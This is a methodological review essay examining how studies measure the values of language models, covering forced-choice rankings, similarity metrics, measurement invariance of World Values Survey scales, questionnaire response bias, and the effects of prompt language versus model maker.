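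In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues respond to the broader objection that forced choice leaves models no way to express indifference, though they don't address Khan and colleagues' experiment there. They argue that models can express it by picking the same letter whichever order the options come in. GPT-4o did this when offered $3,000 or a car, always answering "A", but it chose by content when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and across many models this made the fitted utilities predict choices better.

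This answer deals well with true indifference. If GPT-4o had been completely indifferent to nationality, averaging over both orders should have removed the ranking, yet both teams found one. GPT-4o therefore probably leans towards some countries when it has to choose. The appendix can't establish that this leaning would affect anything when the model is free to decline.

The neutral answer is hard to interpret too. When asked whose lives matter more, models may choose "no preference" because it is the approved answer, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may report no preference even when its choices show one. If every model gives the approved answer, their scores bunch in the middle of the scale, which hides their differences much as a ceiling effect does at the top.

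Forced choice hides differences in how willing models are to take sides. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. In concrete dilemmas, Llama models still mostly picked a side, while versions of one Mistral model were neutral in nearly all of them. Whether a conflict between two values has a general answer is itself a question of values, and a forced choice can't show that these models differ on it.

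Discarding the neutral answers leaves few comparisons for ranking the values. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them has only 12 left. Mahajan and colleagues had this problem when they checked whether models' abstract rankings matched their choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1-405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when the model could not answer neutrally. When it could be neutral on the abstract questions only, the correlation rose to about 0.7, probably because the weakest preferences dropped out. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

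Newer models are also consistent in their forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. This figure measures each model's consistency with itself, so all seven could reach it with different rankings.

A single ranking may also be too simple a description of one model. If a model followed a single ranking and picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, broke this rule on moral dilemmas in ways that random noise doesn't explain. If a model switches between several rankings, two models could have similar average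 scores but use each ranking in different situations.

### A dashboard of favourites

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses forced-choice questions to measure which people, companies and countries AI models favor. In one question, the model picks which of two countries' growing influence it would welcome more. The models tested include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, report "clear differences in who AIs favor".

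They ask each question once in each order, with the models' thinking switched off, and drop refusals. They convert the wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the pairings. As with utilities, a large lead may come from a strong preference or from a slight but consistent one. If a model's choices follow a perfectly consistent order, the gaps between the best-fitting ratings grow without limit, however weak its preferences are.

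The ratings are also relative to the other names on the list, so a model that trusts every company and a model that trusts none can have identical ratings if they rank the companies in the same order. The dashboard is therefore useful for checking whether two models rank Japan and France differently, but it is a poor measure of how far apart their opinions of either country are.

### Questions that divide countries and questions that divide models

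The questions behind the cultural map and the ones Pourdavood chose separate countries well, but they don't necessarily separate models, which shared the top rating for homosexuality. Models may differ more on matters that no national survey covers, such as whether to follow a user's instructions when they conflict with another person's privacy. Mahajan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jifan Zhang and others that looked for such conflicts in the principles developers write for their models and found that models resolved them differently.

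Searching for questions on which models disagree shows where they differ, but it exaggerates how much they differ overall. Part of the exaggeration is statistical. With ten models, an estimate of their standard deviation on one question has an error of about 24%. If several hundred questions all divided the models equally and a researcher kept the 10% with the highest estimates, those questions would seem to divide the models about 40% more than they do. Choosing the questions with one set of models and measuring the spread with another would avoid this.

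Results may not extend to other subjects, whatever questions a survey asks. Khan and colleagues tested this with social psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism and long-term orientation. They divided 65 countries among five models, and each model answered as people from its 13 countries. They then grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, and again using every smaller combination of dimensions.

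Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the grouping based on all six hardly better than chance, both in the models' answers and in the human data. With five of the six dimensions, the match rose above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical groups. Some of that rise is automatic, because those five are also part of the full set. The experiment also measured how models portray countries, not how the models' own answers differ. Even so, it suggests that agreement on the map's two axes may not mean agreement on everything else.

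### Same order, different strength

Once the answers are in, a researcher needs a number for how similar two models are. Many studies use the Pearson correlation. For two profiles x and y, each a list of scores, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two profiles. Subtracting the averages removes any difference in overall level, and the division removes any difference in strength. The Euclidean distance keeps both:

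d = √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

Suppose one model scores three values (2, 4, 6) and another scores them (4, 5, 6). The deviations from their averages are (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1), so the correlation is perfect, at 4 ÷ √(8 × 2) = 1, even though the distance between the models is √(4 + 1 + 0) ≈ 2.2. Two models can also have a small distance but a low correlation.

| Profiles | Correlation | Euclidean distance |
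|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6) and (4, 5, 6) | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| (5.0, 5.1, 5.2) and (5.2, 5.1, 5.0) | −1.0 | 0.3 |

By correlation, the second pair are complete opposites, though a user would hardly notice the difference between them.

Neither score reflects how much a model's answers vary. If one model always answers 5, and another answers 1 half the time and 9 the other half, both average 5 and the distance between their averages is zero. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole distributions by measuring the minimum distance the answers in one would have to move to match the other. Here every answer has to move four points, so the distance is 4.

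### Ten models and 3,000 dilemmas

One of the strongest claims of homogenization rests on a correlation. Huang and colleagues tested five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each value in Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement or benevolence. The team divided the 20 actions into five questions with four options each. A model's profile records, for each of the ten values, the share of the model's choices that went to that value minus the 10% expected from random choice. Every pair of profiles correlated at 0.99 or 1.00.

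A random chooser would not get such a score. The 15,000 questions offer each value 6,000 times, so a random chooser would pick each about 1,500 times, or 10% of its choices. Subtracting that 10% leaves only small chance deviations, which on average would have a correlation of about 0 with a real model's profile. The agreement therefore doesn't come from offering some values more often than others.

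But the profiles could match almost perfectly even if the models often gave different advice. Suppose that two models choose independently, and that in each question both have a 40% chance of picking one option and chances of 30%, 20% and 10% of picking the others, depending on the values involved. They would choose the same action only

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30%

of the time, hardly more than the 25% expected from random choice. Yet after 15,000 questions, chance would shift each value's share by only about 0.2 percentage points, while the shares themselves would range from about 4% to 16%. The two profiles would correlate at more than 0.99. Real models probably agree much more often than this, but a correlation between profiles can't establish how often.

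The human comparison has the opposite problem. Correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, which makes people look far more diverse than the models, but each of the 47 people answered only about 107 questions. Huang and colleagues chose that number to keep the margin of error for how often a person picks a value when it is offered to at most 15 percentage points. Chance shifts a value's share of all a person's choices by about 2.6 points, about twelve times as much as for a model.

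If all 47 people had exactly the same priorities as the two models in the example, their profiles would typically correlate at only about 0.7. Chance alone would make the correlations among the 1,081 possible pairs range from roughly −0.4 to 0.97. The real range is wider, so people probably differ, but much less than the raw correlations suggest. A fairer test would give each model a random set of 107 questions too.

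Averaging the people removes most of this noise, and the contrast disappears. The average human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99. If a correlation this high shows that the ten models share the same values, it also shows that they share them with the average of these Americans. Huang and colleagues report that the profiles of models and people still fall in separate regions when plotted, mainly because the models' preferences are stronger, which a correlation does not measure.

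Some of the agreement may also come from the way GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the options. In one example, a parent is upset that an ex-partner plans to introduce their son to a new girlfriend. The options include proposing a meeting to revisit their agreement, insisting on being consulted about all future plans, and reminding the ex-partner of family traditions. Many people would recommend the meeting, whatever their values, because it is the most sensible advice. On a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, the same ten models were less alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models' answers, while the correlation between every pair of the other models was above 0.85.

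### Do 106 models share a narrow core?

The largest study of this kind, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), uses distances. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They did the same with the answers of about 95,000 human respondents, and concluded that models converge on a "highly concentrated, idealized value core" outside the range of human diversity.

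The models answered each question against 625 backgrounds, which combined different levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy, while the people answered the ordinary survey. The study finds that such backgrounds shift models' values, so the gap between models and people partly reflects this difference. The scoring also differs. The formula for models adds or subtracts each answer depending on whether it supports a value, while the formula for people takes a plain average, although the coding of individual answers may already account for whether they support the value.

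Both formulas rely on five language models to judge which questions measure which values. All five decided that people who consider friends important score higher on stimulation and conformity. A reader might have expected benevolence, which in Schwartz's theory covers the welfare of people close to us. Most of the large commercial models in the study's main table score highest on stimulation, so decisions like this one could affect the main result.

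The distance column in that table gives each model's distance from the average human, not from other models. Two models can be equally far from that average in opposite directions. But any two models must be at least as far apart as the difference between their values in the column. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the human average and Hunyuan-7B, a small Chinese model, is 0.410, so they are at least 1.09 apart. The largest Wasserstein distance between any two countries is 0.484. A Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the distance between the averages, so no two countries' averages are more than 0.484 apart.

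The result also doesn't depend on Gemini or on small models. GPT-4o-mini, at 1.138, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5, at 0.536, are at least 0.60 apart. The mismatch between the two tests affects the comparison with countries, but the models all took the same test, and they are not tightly clustered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a section headed "Different LLMs Hold Different Values", where they report that smaller models are scattered and that versions from the same family diverge.

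One part of the claim does concern narrowness, but within individual models. In 11 of the 21 models that the team examined closely, the model's answers varied less than those of people in any country. This compares one model's variation with differences among many people, as the comparison with a panel of physicians does, so it doesn't show whether the models agree with one another.

The impression of a single core comes largely from a picture in which the models form tight groups at the edge of a broad human cloud. The team drew it with UMAP, which flattens many dimensions into two while trying to keep close neighbours together. UMAP doesn't reliably preserve long distances or the size of clusters. Because the team fixed the picture's layout using human data, models that don't closely resemble anyone can end up side by side, next to the same few unusual people. The table uses the study's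 figures to show how much the flattening changes the distances from the human average for five OpenAI models. It gives each distance first in the original ten dimensions and then in the picture, which has its own units.

| Model | Distance in ten dimensions | Distance in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 5.275 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 3.876 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.027 | 4.823 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.066 | 5.032 |
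| GPT-4o-mini | 1.138 | 4.728 |

GPT-4o is the closest of the five to the average human in ten dimensions and the furthest away in the picture.

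## Do the survey's axes mean the same thing for a machine?

The cultural map can condense ten questions into two axes because people's answers are correlated. People who accept homosexuality, for example, are more likely to trust strangers and sign petitions, so a single self-expression score can summarize a pattern of answers. If models' answers aren't correlated in the same way, a model and a country can have the same score but very different patterns of answers.

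Survey researchers face the same problem when they compare countries. They need measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in every group. They still disagree about whether the WVS's value scales meet this condition and how much it matters.

### What does invariance require?

Suppose a survey measures tolerance with ten-point questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality. A simple model of each answer is

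answer = intercept + loading × tolerance

The loading is how many points the answer rises with each extra unit of tolerance, and the intercept is the answer of someone whose tolerance is zero. *Measurement Invariance*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes three increasingly strict levels of invariance.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
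| Configural | Which questions depend on tolerance | The general structure only |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How tolerance varies with other things, such as income |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average tolerance |

Suppose countries A and B both have an average tolerance of 4 and a loading of 1. In A the intercept is 2, so the average answer is 6. In B, people are reluctant to admit tolerance to an interviewer and answer one point lower regardless of their views, which lowers the intercept to 1 and the average answer to 5. The loadings match, but anyone who compares the averages will wrongly conclude that B is less tolerant. The cultural map compares averages, so by this standard it needs scalar invariance.

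### Are the value scales comparable across countries?

In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested both of the map's axes on WVS data from 1981 to 2014. Sokolov (2018) reports in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that they concluded the scores were mostly not comparable, except among a few Western post-industrial societies.

Sokolov's own test covered the index of emancipative values, which Welzel developed from the self-expression axis. The index has twelve questions in four groups: autonomy, choice, equality and voice. In each of ten cultural zones, at least one question had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or statistically insignificant, so the index failed even the configural level. In a newer kind of test that tolerates small differences in loadings and intercepts, only "choice", which covers divorce, abortion and homosexuality, was comparable across all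 the countries.

The cultural map uses two of those three questions, but the one on homosexuality counts mainly towards self-expression and the one on abortion mainly towards secular values. So the questions that work best together across countries don't form either of the map's axes.

Other scales have had mixed results. *Using Alignment Optimization to Test the Measurement Invariance of Gender Role Attitudes* (Lomazzi, 2018) found the WVS questions on gender roles acceptably comparable in 35 of 59 countries. Wightman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the European Social Survey's short questionnaire on Schwartz's values reached metric invariance, which isn't enough to justify comparing averages.

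Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reject the standard. They argue that national patterns "exist in their own right", so a value score can be valid for countries even if answers to its questions are only weakly correlated among individuals. They prefer to test whether the score correlates with things outside the survey. Sokolov quotes their claim that their value scores explain 60% to 80% of the differences among some 100 countries in economic development, cultural legacy and the performance of institutions.

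### Does the trait cause the answers, or do the answers make up the score?

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between reflective and formative measures. In a reflective measure, an underlying trait causes the answers. Anxiety causes both worry and poor sleep, so the two tend to rise together, and a questionnaire that dropped one would still measure anxiety. In a formative measure, the parts make up the score. Rent, food and fuel make up the cost of living whether or not their prices move together, and an index without rent would measure something else.

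Invariance tests check whether answers correlate in the same way everywhere, so they make sense only for reflective measures. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* gives a political example of a formative measure. Some people think democracy means rule by religious leaders, and others think it means rule by the army. Both views are mistaken, but there's no reason to expect the same person to hold both.

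Welzel and Inglehart say that their value scores are formative. Lomazzi finds this less convincing because Inglehart and Wayne Baker had used factor analysis, a technique for reflective measures, on the map's ten questions. Sokolov adds that if a future survey left out one component of emancipative values, researchers would readily estimate it from the others, which they could not do with a truly formative measure.

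The map is hard to classify because its scores are weighted sums, which suits the formative view, but the weights come from correlations between answers. Daryani and colleagues weight the questions equally, which fits the formative view better, although they follow the original map in assigning questions to axes.

In *Non-invariance?* (2023), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues attribute much of the failure to a mathematical limit on correlations. When a country's average is near the end of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, which limits how strongly they can correlate. Suppose 5% of people say yes to one question and 50% say yes to another. Even if everyone in the 5% also says yes to the second question, the correlation is only about 0.23. If both shares were 50%, it could reach 1. Low correlations in a country therefore don't prove that its people understand the questions differently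 from people elsewhere.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that versions of factor analysis designed for answers in ordered categories can deal with this. They also object that links to outside outcomes can't replace invariance tests, because those links can be trusted only if the scores are comparable. In Sokolov's analysis, countries that score higher on "choice" tend to have fewer people willing to fight for their country. Correcting the "choice" scores for measurement error weakened this correlation from −0.50 to −0.44. In Sokolov's simulations, errors shared by everyone in a country could double the correlation between two attitudes.

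Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, answer with a mathematical proof that differences in averages on closed scales alone produce non-invariance. This supports their narrower point that a failed test is inconclusive, but it doesn't show that the scores are comparable. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* takes the sensible middle position that an imperfect measure may reveal the direction of a relationship even if the exact numbers are unreliable. On the map, that would make "this country is more self-expressive than that one" more credible than a distance of 0.4 units.

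### Can a single model have a structure?

The dispute also applies to models, for which invariance is harder to test. Invariance concerns how answers vary together across respondents, and a model that always gives the same ten answers has no variation to examine. Researchers therefore need many runs of one model or many different models. The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the map are too few, because with ten respondents, even unrelated questions can easily have correlations as high as 0.6 by chance.

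Most of the evidence comes from personality questionnaires. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to 365 people and to three GPT models, running each model about 400 times at varying temperatures. Answers to the 60-item questionnaire should fall into six groups, one for each trait it measures. The human answers came close, with seven mostly sensible groups, though they fitted the six-trait model only moderately well. For GPT-3.5, the same analysis produced correlations above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. A newer version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the analysis couldn't be done.

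These results are weaker evidence against stable traits than they seem. If one person answered a questionnaire 400 times, the answers would differ mostly by chance, and no structure would appear even if the person's traits were real. Peereboom and colleagues assumed that a model resembles a population, but they acknowledge that it might resemble an individual, and that nobody can validate a questionnaire on one individual.

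*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gave models personas to vary the respondents, but still found that a standard personality questionnaire was not invariant between people and the models tested.

### When models agree with opposite statements

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models, each treated as one respondent, with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. The questionnaire mixes statements such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A respondent with a response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the question, gives similar answers to both.

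For each respondent, the team averaged the answers to the statements and, separately, the answers to their opposites. Across respondents, these two averages have

covariance = variance of the bias − variance of the trait

The sign of the correlation therefore shows whether respondents differ mainly in the trait (negative) or in bias (positive). The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. The share of the differences due to bias is (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is the correlation, which gives 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

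Bias could also account for a high share of the variation if models had almost identical traits, because little else would vary. But most models were near the midpoint of every trait scale, where a model ends up if it gives the same answer to opposite statements. Much of the similarity in their trait scores may therefore come from answers that don't depend on what the statements mean.

Biased answers can look very reliable. Across 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96 out of a maximum of 1 for models' answers on tests with few or no reversed items. It fell to about zero on tests with an even balance of reversed and unreversed items. Reliability means that a measurement gives consistent results, while validity means that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Nguyen and Ahmad make the same distinction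 about their noise-to-signal ratio, which a model with a strong and steady bias would pass easily.

Averaged over the tests, the bias was 0.23 for the ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, and 0.48 for the open models, compared with 0.09 for the average human respondent. Meyer and colleagues did not test values, so their percentages may not apply to the cultural map.

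The map is partly protected against a model that always picks the first or lowest option, because the survey questions don't all run in the same direction. Such a model would pick the answers for being very happy, trusting most people and having signed a petition, which all count towards self-expression, but also the answer that homosexuality is never justifiable, which counts against it. The trust answer alone puts the model 1.6 standard deviations above the average respondent, while the answer on homosexuality puts it roughly one below. The model would therefore probably land in the self-expressive half of the map whatever the questions asked.

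This could contribute to the positions in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, but it can't fully explain them, since three of those models gave homosexuality the top rating. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing every scale at once doesn't solve the problem. They suggest reversing half of them, which they have not yet tried. Like other biases, this one can make models look more diverse or more alike than they are.

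### Models differ, but perhaps not on the intended traits

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for structure in models' answers. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires covering personality, values, well-being and other subjects, calculated one score per questionnaire and applied PCA. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models, and the second for 12.0%.

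The main component did not correspond to any one trait the questionnaires were designed to measure. Models at one end were readier to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. This description is only partial, because six properties of the statements, as rated by people, together explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly each statement was related to the component. Models told to answer as a typical human tended to disagree less with statements about inner experience, so some of their usual disagreement seems to concern what an AI should say about itself.

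The component also separated closely related models. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, a gap of over half the range of all 50 models. Such gaps reflect real differences in answers, but the questionnaires' names alone are not enough reason to interpret them as differences in empathy or emotional control.

Two models could agree about abortion and religion but get different coordinates on the cultural map because one answers the question about its own happiness as if it had feelings and the other is reluctant to claim any.

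### Evidence that some structure survives

Not every test fails. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study that found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes work in which researchers inferred models' values from text the models wrote freely, instead of from ratings. The resulting profiles largely reproduced the circle in Schwartz's theory, which places compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. So at least some of the failures may come from the questionnaire format.

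Models can also reproduce human structure when researchers train them to imitate people. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) trained two small models this way and tested them on 20 personality items held out of training. The loadings matched human ones at 0.85 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.99 was the practical ceiling. Some of the match is automatic, because the method feeds the known correlations between human traits into the model. The study also tests how well a model can play many different people, whereas the cultural map usually shows the answers a model gives by default.

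### What can a map describe without measuring a trait?

The strongest defence of the map is that it doesn't need to measure anything inside a model. Daryani and colleagues score survey respondents and models by the same rule, so any gap between them "reflects the responses rather than the scoring". Someone who asks a chatbot whether abortion is justifiable gets its answer whether or not a trait produced it. A map can be a useful summary of many such answers, as a price index is of many prices.

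This defence supports claims about answers to the ten questions. A researcher can say that a model's answers, scored like a person's, are closer to the Dutch average than to the Jordanian one, or that a new version of a model answers differently from the old one. The researcher can also say that all the models in a study scored on the self-expressive side, as long as "self-expressive" only names the score. The researcher still has to report the wording and the order of the options, because both helped produce the answers.

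A descriptive map doesn't support the claim that two models with the same coordinates have the same values, or that a model near Finland will answer other questions as Finns do. Among people, a score on a few questions can stand in for many others because the answers are related. A descriptive map doesn't assume that this holds for models, so it gives no basis for predicting their answers to questions they weren't asked.

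Researchers could justify some of these stronger claims if models passed Welzel and Inglehart's own test, which is whether scores predict anything outside the questionnaire. So far the correlations look weak. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which the weight models gave to a value correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with their ratings of related actions, and another in which models' values correlated at less than 0.3 with their choices about donations. A correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variation, far below the 60% to 80% reported for countries. National averages have an advantage, though, because they cancel out individual noise.

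Neither study used the map's coordinates, so the map might do better. Divorce would make a good test, since it is not among the ten questions, but people's views on it correlate closely with their answers to two of them. If models with higher self-expression scores also gave more accepting advice to users considering divorce, we could learn something about models from the axis beyond the answers used to calculate it.

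## Do models differ by maker, by country of origin or by the language of the question?

If an American model answers a question about divorce in English and a Chinese model answers it in Chinese, their answers may differ because of the maker, the maker's country or the language. To separate these effects, a researcher has to ask every model the same questions in every language, then estimate how much of the variation in the answers comes from each source.

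### Dividing up the variation

The usual method treats each answer as a sum:

answer = overall average + model + language + question + interactions + noise

The model term is how far a model's answers are above or below the average across all languages and questions, and the other terms work the same way. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, language interacts with question if Chinese prompts lower the ratings of homosexuality but not those of divorce.

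Suppose two models rate how justifiable divorce is:

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 6 |
| Model B | 8 | 5 |

The overall average is 7. Language moves an answer 1.5 points up or down, and the model moves it 0.5 points. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so language contributes 1.5² = 2.25 and the model 0.5² = 0.25, or 90% and 10% of the total. A study conducted only in English would show the one-point gap between the models, but the first column would look the same if language had no effect. A study of model A alone would show the effect of language but not the difference between models, so neither study could show which effect is larger.

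The effects of maker and country are harder to separate, because nobody can observe the same model with a different origin. A country's effect is an average over its models, so it can depend heavily on which ones a study includes. For example, among the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the cultural map, the horizontal averages of the five American and four Chinese models differ by less than 0.2 map units, while the American models alone have a standard deviation of 2.1. Vertically, the Chinese models average 2.0 units more secular than the American ones, but this difference comes almost entirely from the two smallest Qwen models. The average of the other two Chinese models is within 0.01 units of the American average.

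*How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends treating the models as a random sample if the claim is about language models in general, and as a fixed set if it is only about the models tested. Two models from each country are too few to represent the models those countries produce.

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, varied everything at once, with 11 models from five countries, 16 languages and 14 political topics. Their models wrote short passages instead of answering a survey, and the score was how far a passage leaned when the prompt asked for neutrality. The shares of the total variation follow from their figures:

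| Source | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Language, the same on every topic | 1.0% |
| Language, differing by topic | 6.4% |
| Topic | 3% |
| Model, alone and in combinations | 1.4% |
| Different prompts for the same model, language and topic | 88% |

Without the last row, language accounts for 62% of the variation and the model for 12%. Most of language's share comes from its interaction with topic, so the direction in which a language shifts models depends on the topic. If the team had credited this interaction to topic, language would account for 8% and topic for about 80%. Crediting it to language makes sense for a user who has a topic in mind and wants to know what switching languages would do.

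### Ten Chinese and ten American models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with Chinese and American people in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They used 19 World Values Survey questions on how justifiable actions such as divorce or tax fraud are, and a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The survey data came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. They asked each model every item 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. In further rounds, they told each model in the prompt that it was Chinese or American.

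The team centered each respondent's ratings on that person's average, then calculated the cosine similarity between those ratings and a model's. This makes cosine similarity the same as correlation, so a respondent's overall strictness doesn't affect it.

All 20 models were more similar to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones. On the WVS questions, similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower on average, even though the team compared these respondents with the answers models gave in Chinese. The gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones. This difference of only 0.03 was statistically significant, but the regression counted every pairing of a person with a model as a separate observation. The study had over 5,000 people but only 15 models in this analysis, so the result is much less certain than its p-value indicates. On the moral questionnaire, the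 gap was 0.175, and the models' country of origin had no detectable effect on it.

The gap on the WVS came mainly from four questions. The models and the American respondents were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits without being entitled to them. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American models.

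"American values" is still too strong a description. With only two countries in the comparison, a model has to be closer to one of them, and the Claude model that Pourdavood tested resembled Germans more than Americans. The moral questionnaire is also an odd measure, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, though the models were closer to Americans by a much larger margin.

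The result counts against the idea that a model simply takes on its country's morals. Haslett and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Xuelin Liu and others that had supported this idea. It found individualist values in American models and collectivist values in Chinese ones, but it covered only two models from each country.

### What happens when the language changes?

*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, reports how GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3 answered 260 WVS questions. Each model answered each question 300 times in English, in simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and in traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). In a plot of the 12 combinations of model and language by similarity of answers, the points clustered more by language than by model. All the English points were on one side, and each model's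 two Chinese versions were close together.

On most questions, the language made almost no difference to the answers. Han and Liu measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and largest when they have no answer in common. For all four models, the divergence was close to 0 on most questions and far above 0 on a minority.

These two results are compatible because the plot depends only on how distances compare. Suppose that switching from English to Chinese completely changes a model's answers to 20 of the 260 questions, while two models answering in the same language differ completely on 10. A complete change of answer on one question adds 2 to the squared distance, so the distances are

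between languages: √(20 × 2) = 6.3

between models: √(10 × 2) = 4.5

The points would then cluster by language, even though each model answered 92% of the questions the same way in both languages. Han and Liu don't report how much of the variation comes from language and how much from the model, so their result ranks the two effects but doesn't show how large each is.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) covers more languages. Ten models answered 39 WVS questions and Hofstede's 24, in 11 languages. One set of prompts varied only in language and asked for the perspective of a human. Another was always in English but asked for the perspective of a person of a specific nationality, such as Brazilian or Turkish. A third varied both, and a fourth didn't ask for a perspective. Each prompt was run 12 times, for a total of 332,640 answers.

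The study measures variation by dividing the standard deviation across the 11 countries or languages by the mean. The table gives this figure for people and its average over the models for each of the three conditions.

| WVS question | People | Language changes | Named country changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 39 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Homosexuality | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
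| Abortion | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Suicide | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Importance of knowing about science | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

On average, changing the language moved answers about as much as naming a different country. Little of this movement is due to chance, since repeated runs of one prompt varied by 0.10, and averaging 12 independent runs reduces that to about 0.03. But the effects differed greatly between questions. On homosexuality and abortion, on which countries disagree sharply, models gave nearly the same answer in every language.

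Dividing the standard deviation by the mean exaggerates that contrast. If models' ratings of homosexuality average 8 and countries' ratings average 4, the same standard deviation produces a figure twice as high for countries. With those averages, the standard deviation for countries would be about three times that for models, instead of six.

The changes in a model's answers from one language to another also mostly did not match the differences in the speakers' values. Across Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, their average correlation with the differences between the countries was only 0.10. On individualism, the correlation was 0.36 when only the language changed and 0.78 when the prompt was in English and named the country. The models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, regardless of the language or where the maker was based.

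### One model in the languages of the world

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested only GPT-4o-mini, but in many more languages. They asked it 13 questions on civic and moral behaviour ten times each, using the official wording from every country in the WVS and the European Values Study. A country's score is an average over its languages, weighted by the number of its survey interviews in each.

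The model's answers varied between languages, but not by language family. They matched survey answers best for Western countries. The distances between Western and other countries were mostly smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, a form of homogenization that makes societies look more alike than they are.

How much the model's answers varied by language depended on the subject. The model condemned bribery and tax fraud in nearly every language, and its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex stayed near the Western range. On political violence, its answers varied more than people's do. At one point the text describes the model as stricter than non-Western populations on sexuality and bioethics, but it should be more lenient if its answers are near those of the more accepting Western countries. The main results are in maps and plots without summary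 figures, so it is hard to say how large the compression is.

Some of the compression arises because countries share survey languages. In Kenya, 86% of the interviews were in English, so most of Kenya's score comes from the same English answers that make up all of Britain's. The two countries would look close even if the model answered very differently in Swahili. Spain and Guatemala also have almost the same score, because nearly all their interviews were in Spanish. The study therefore shows what users of a country's survey languages would get from this model, but it can't show that the model treats all languages alike.

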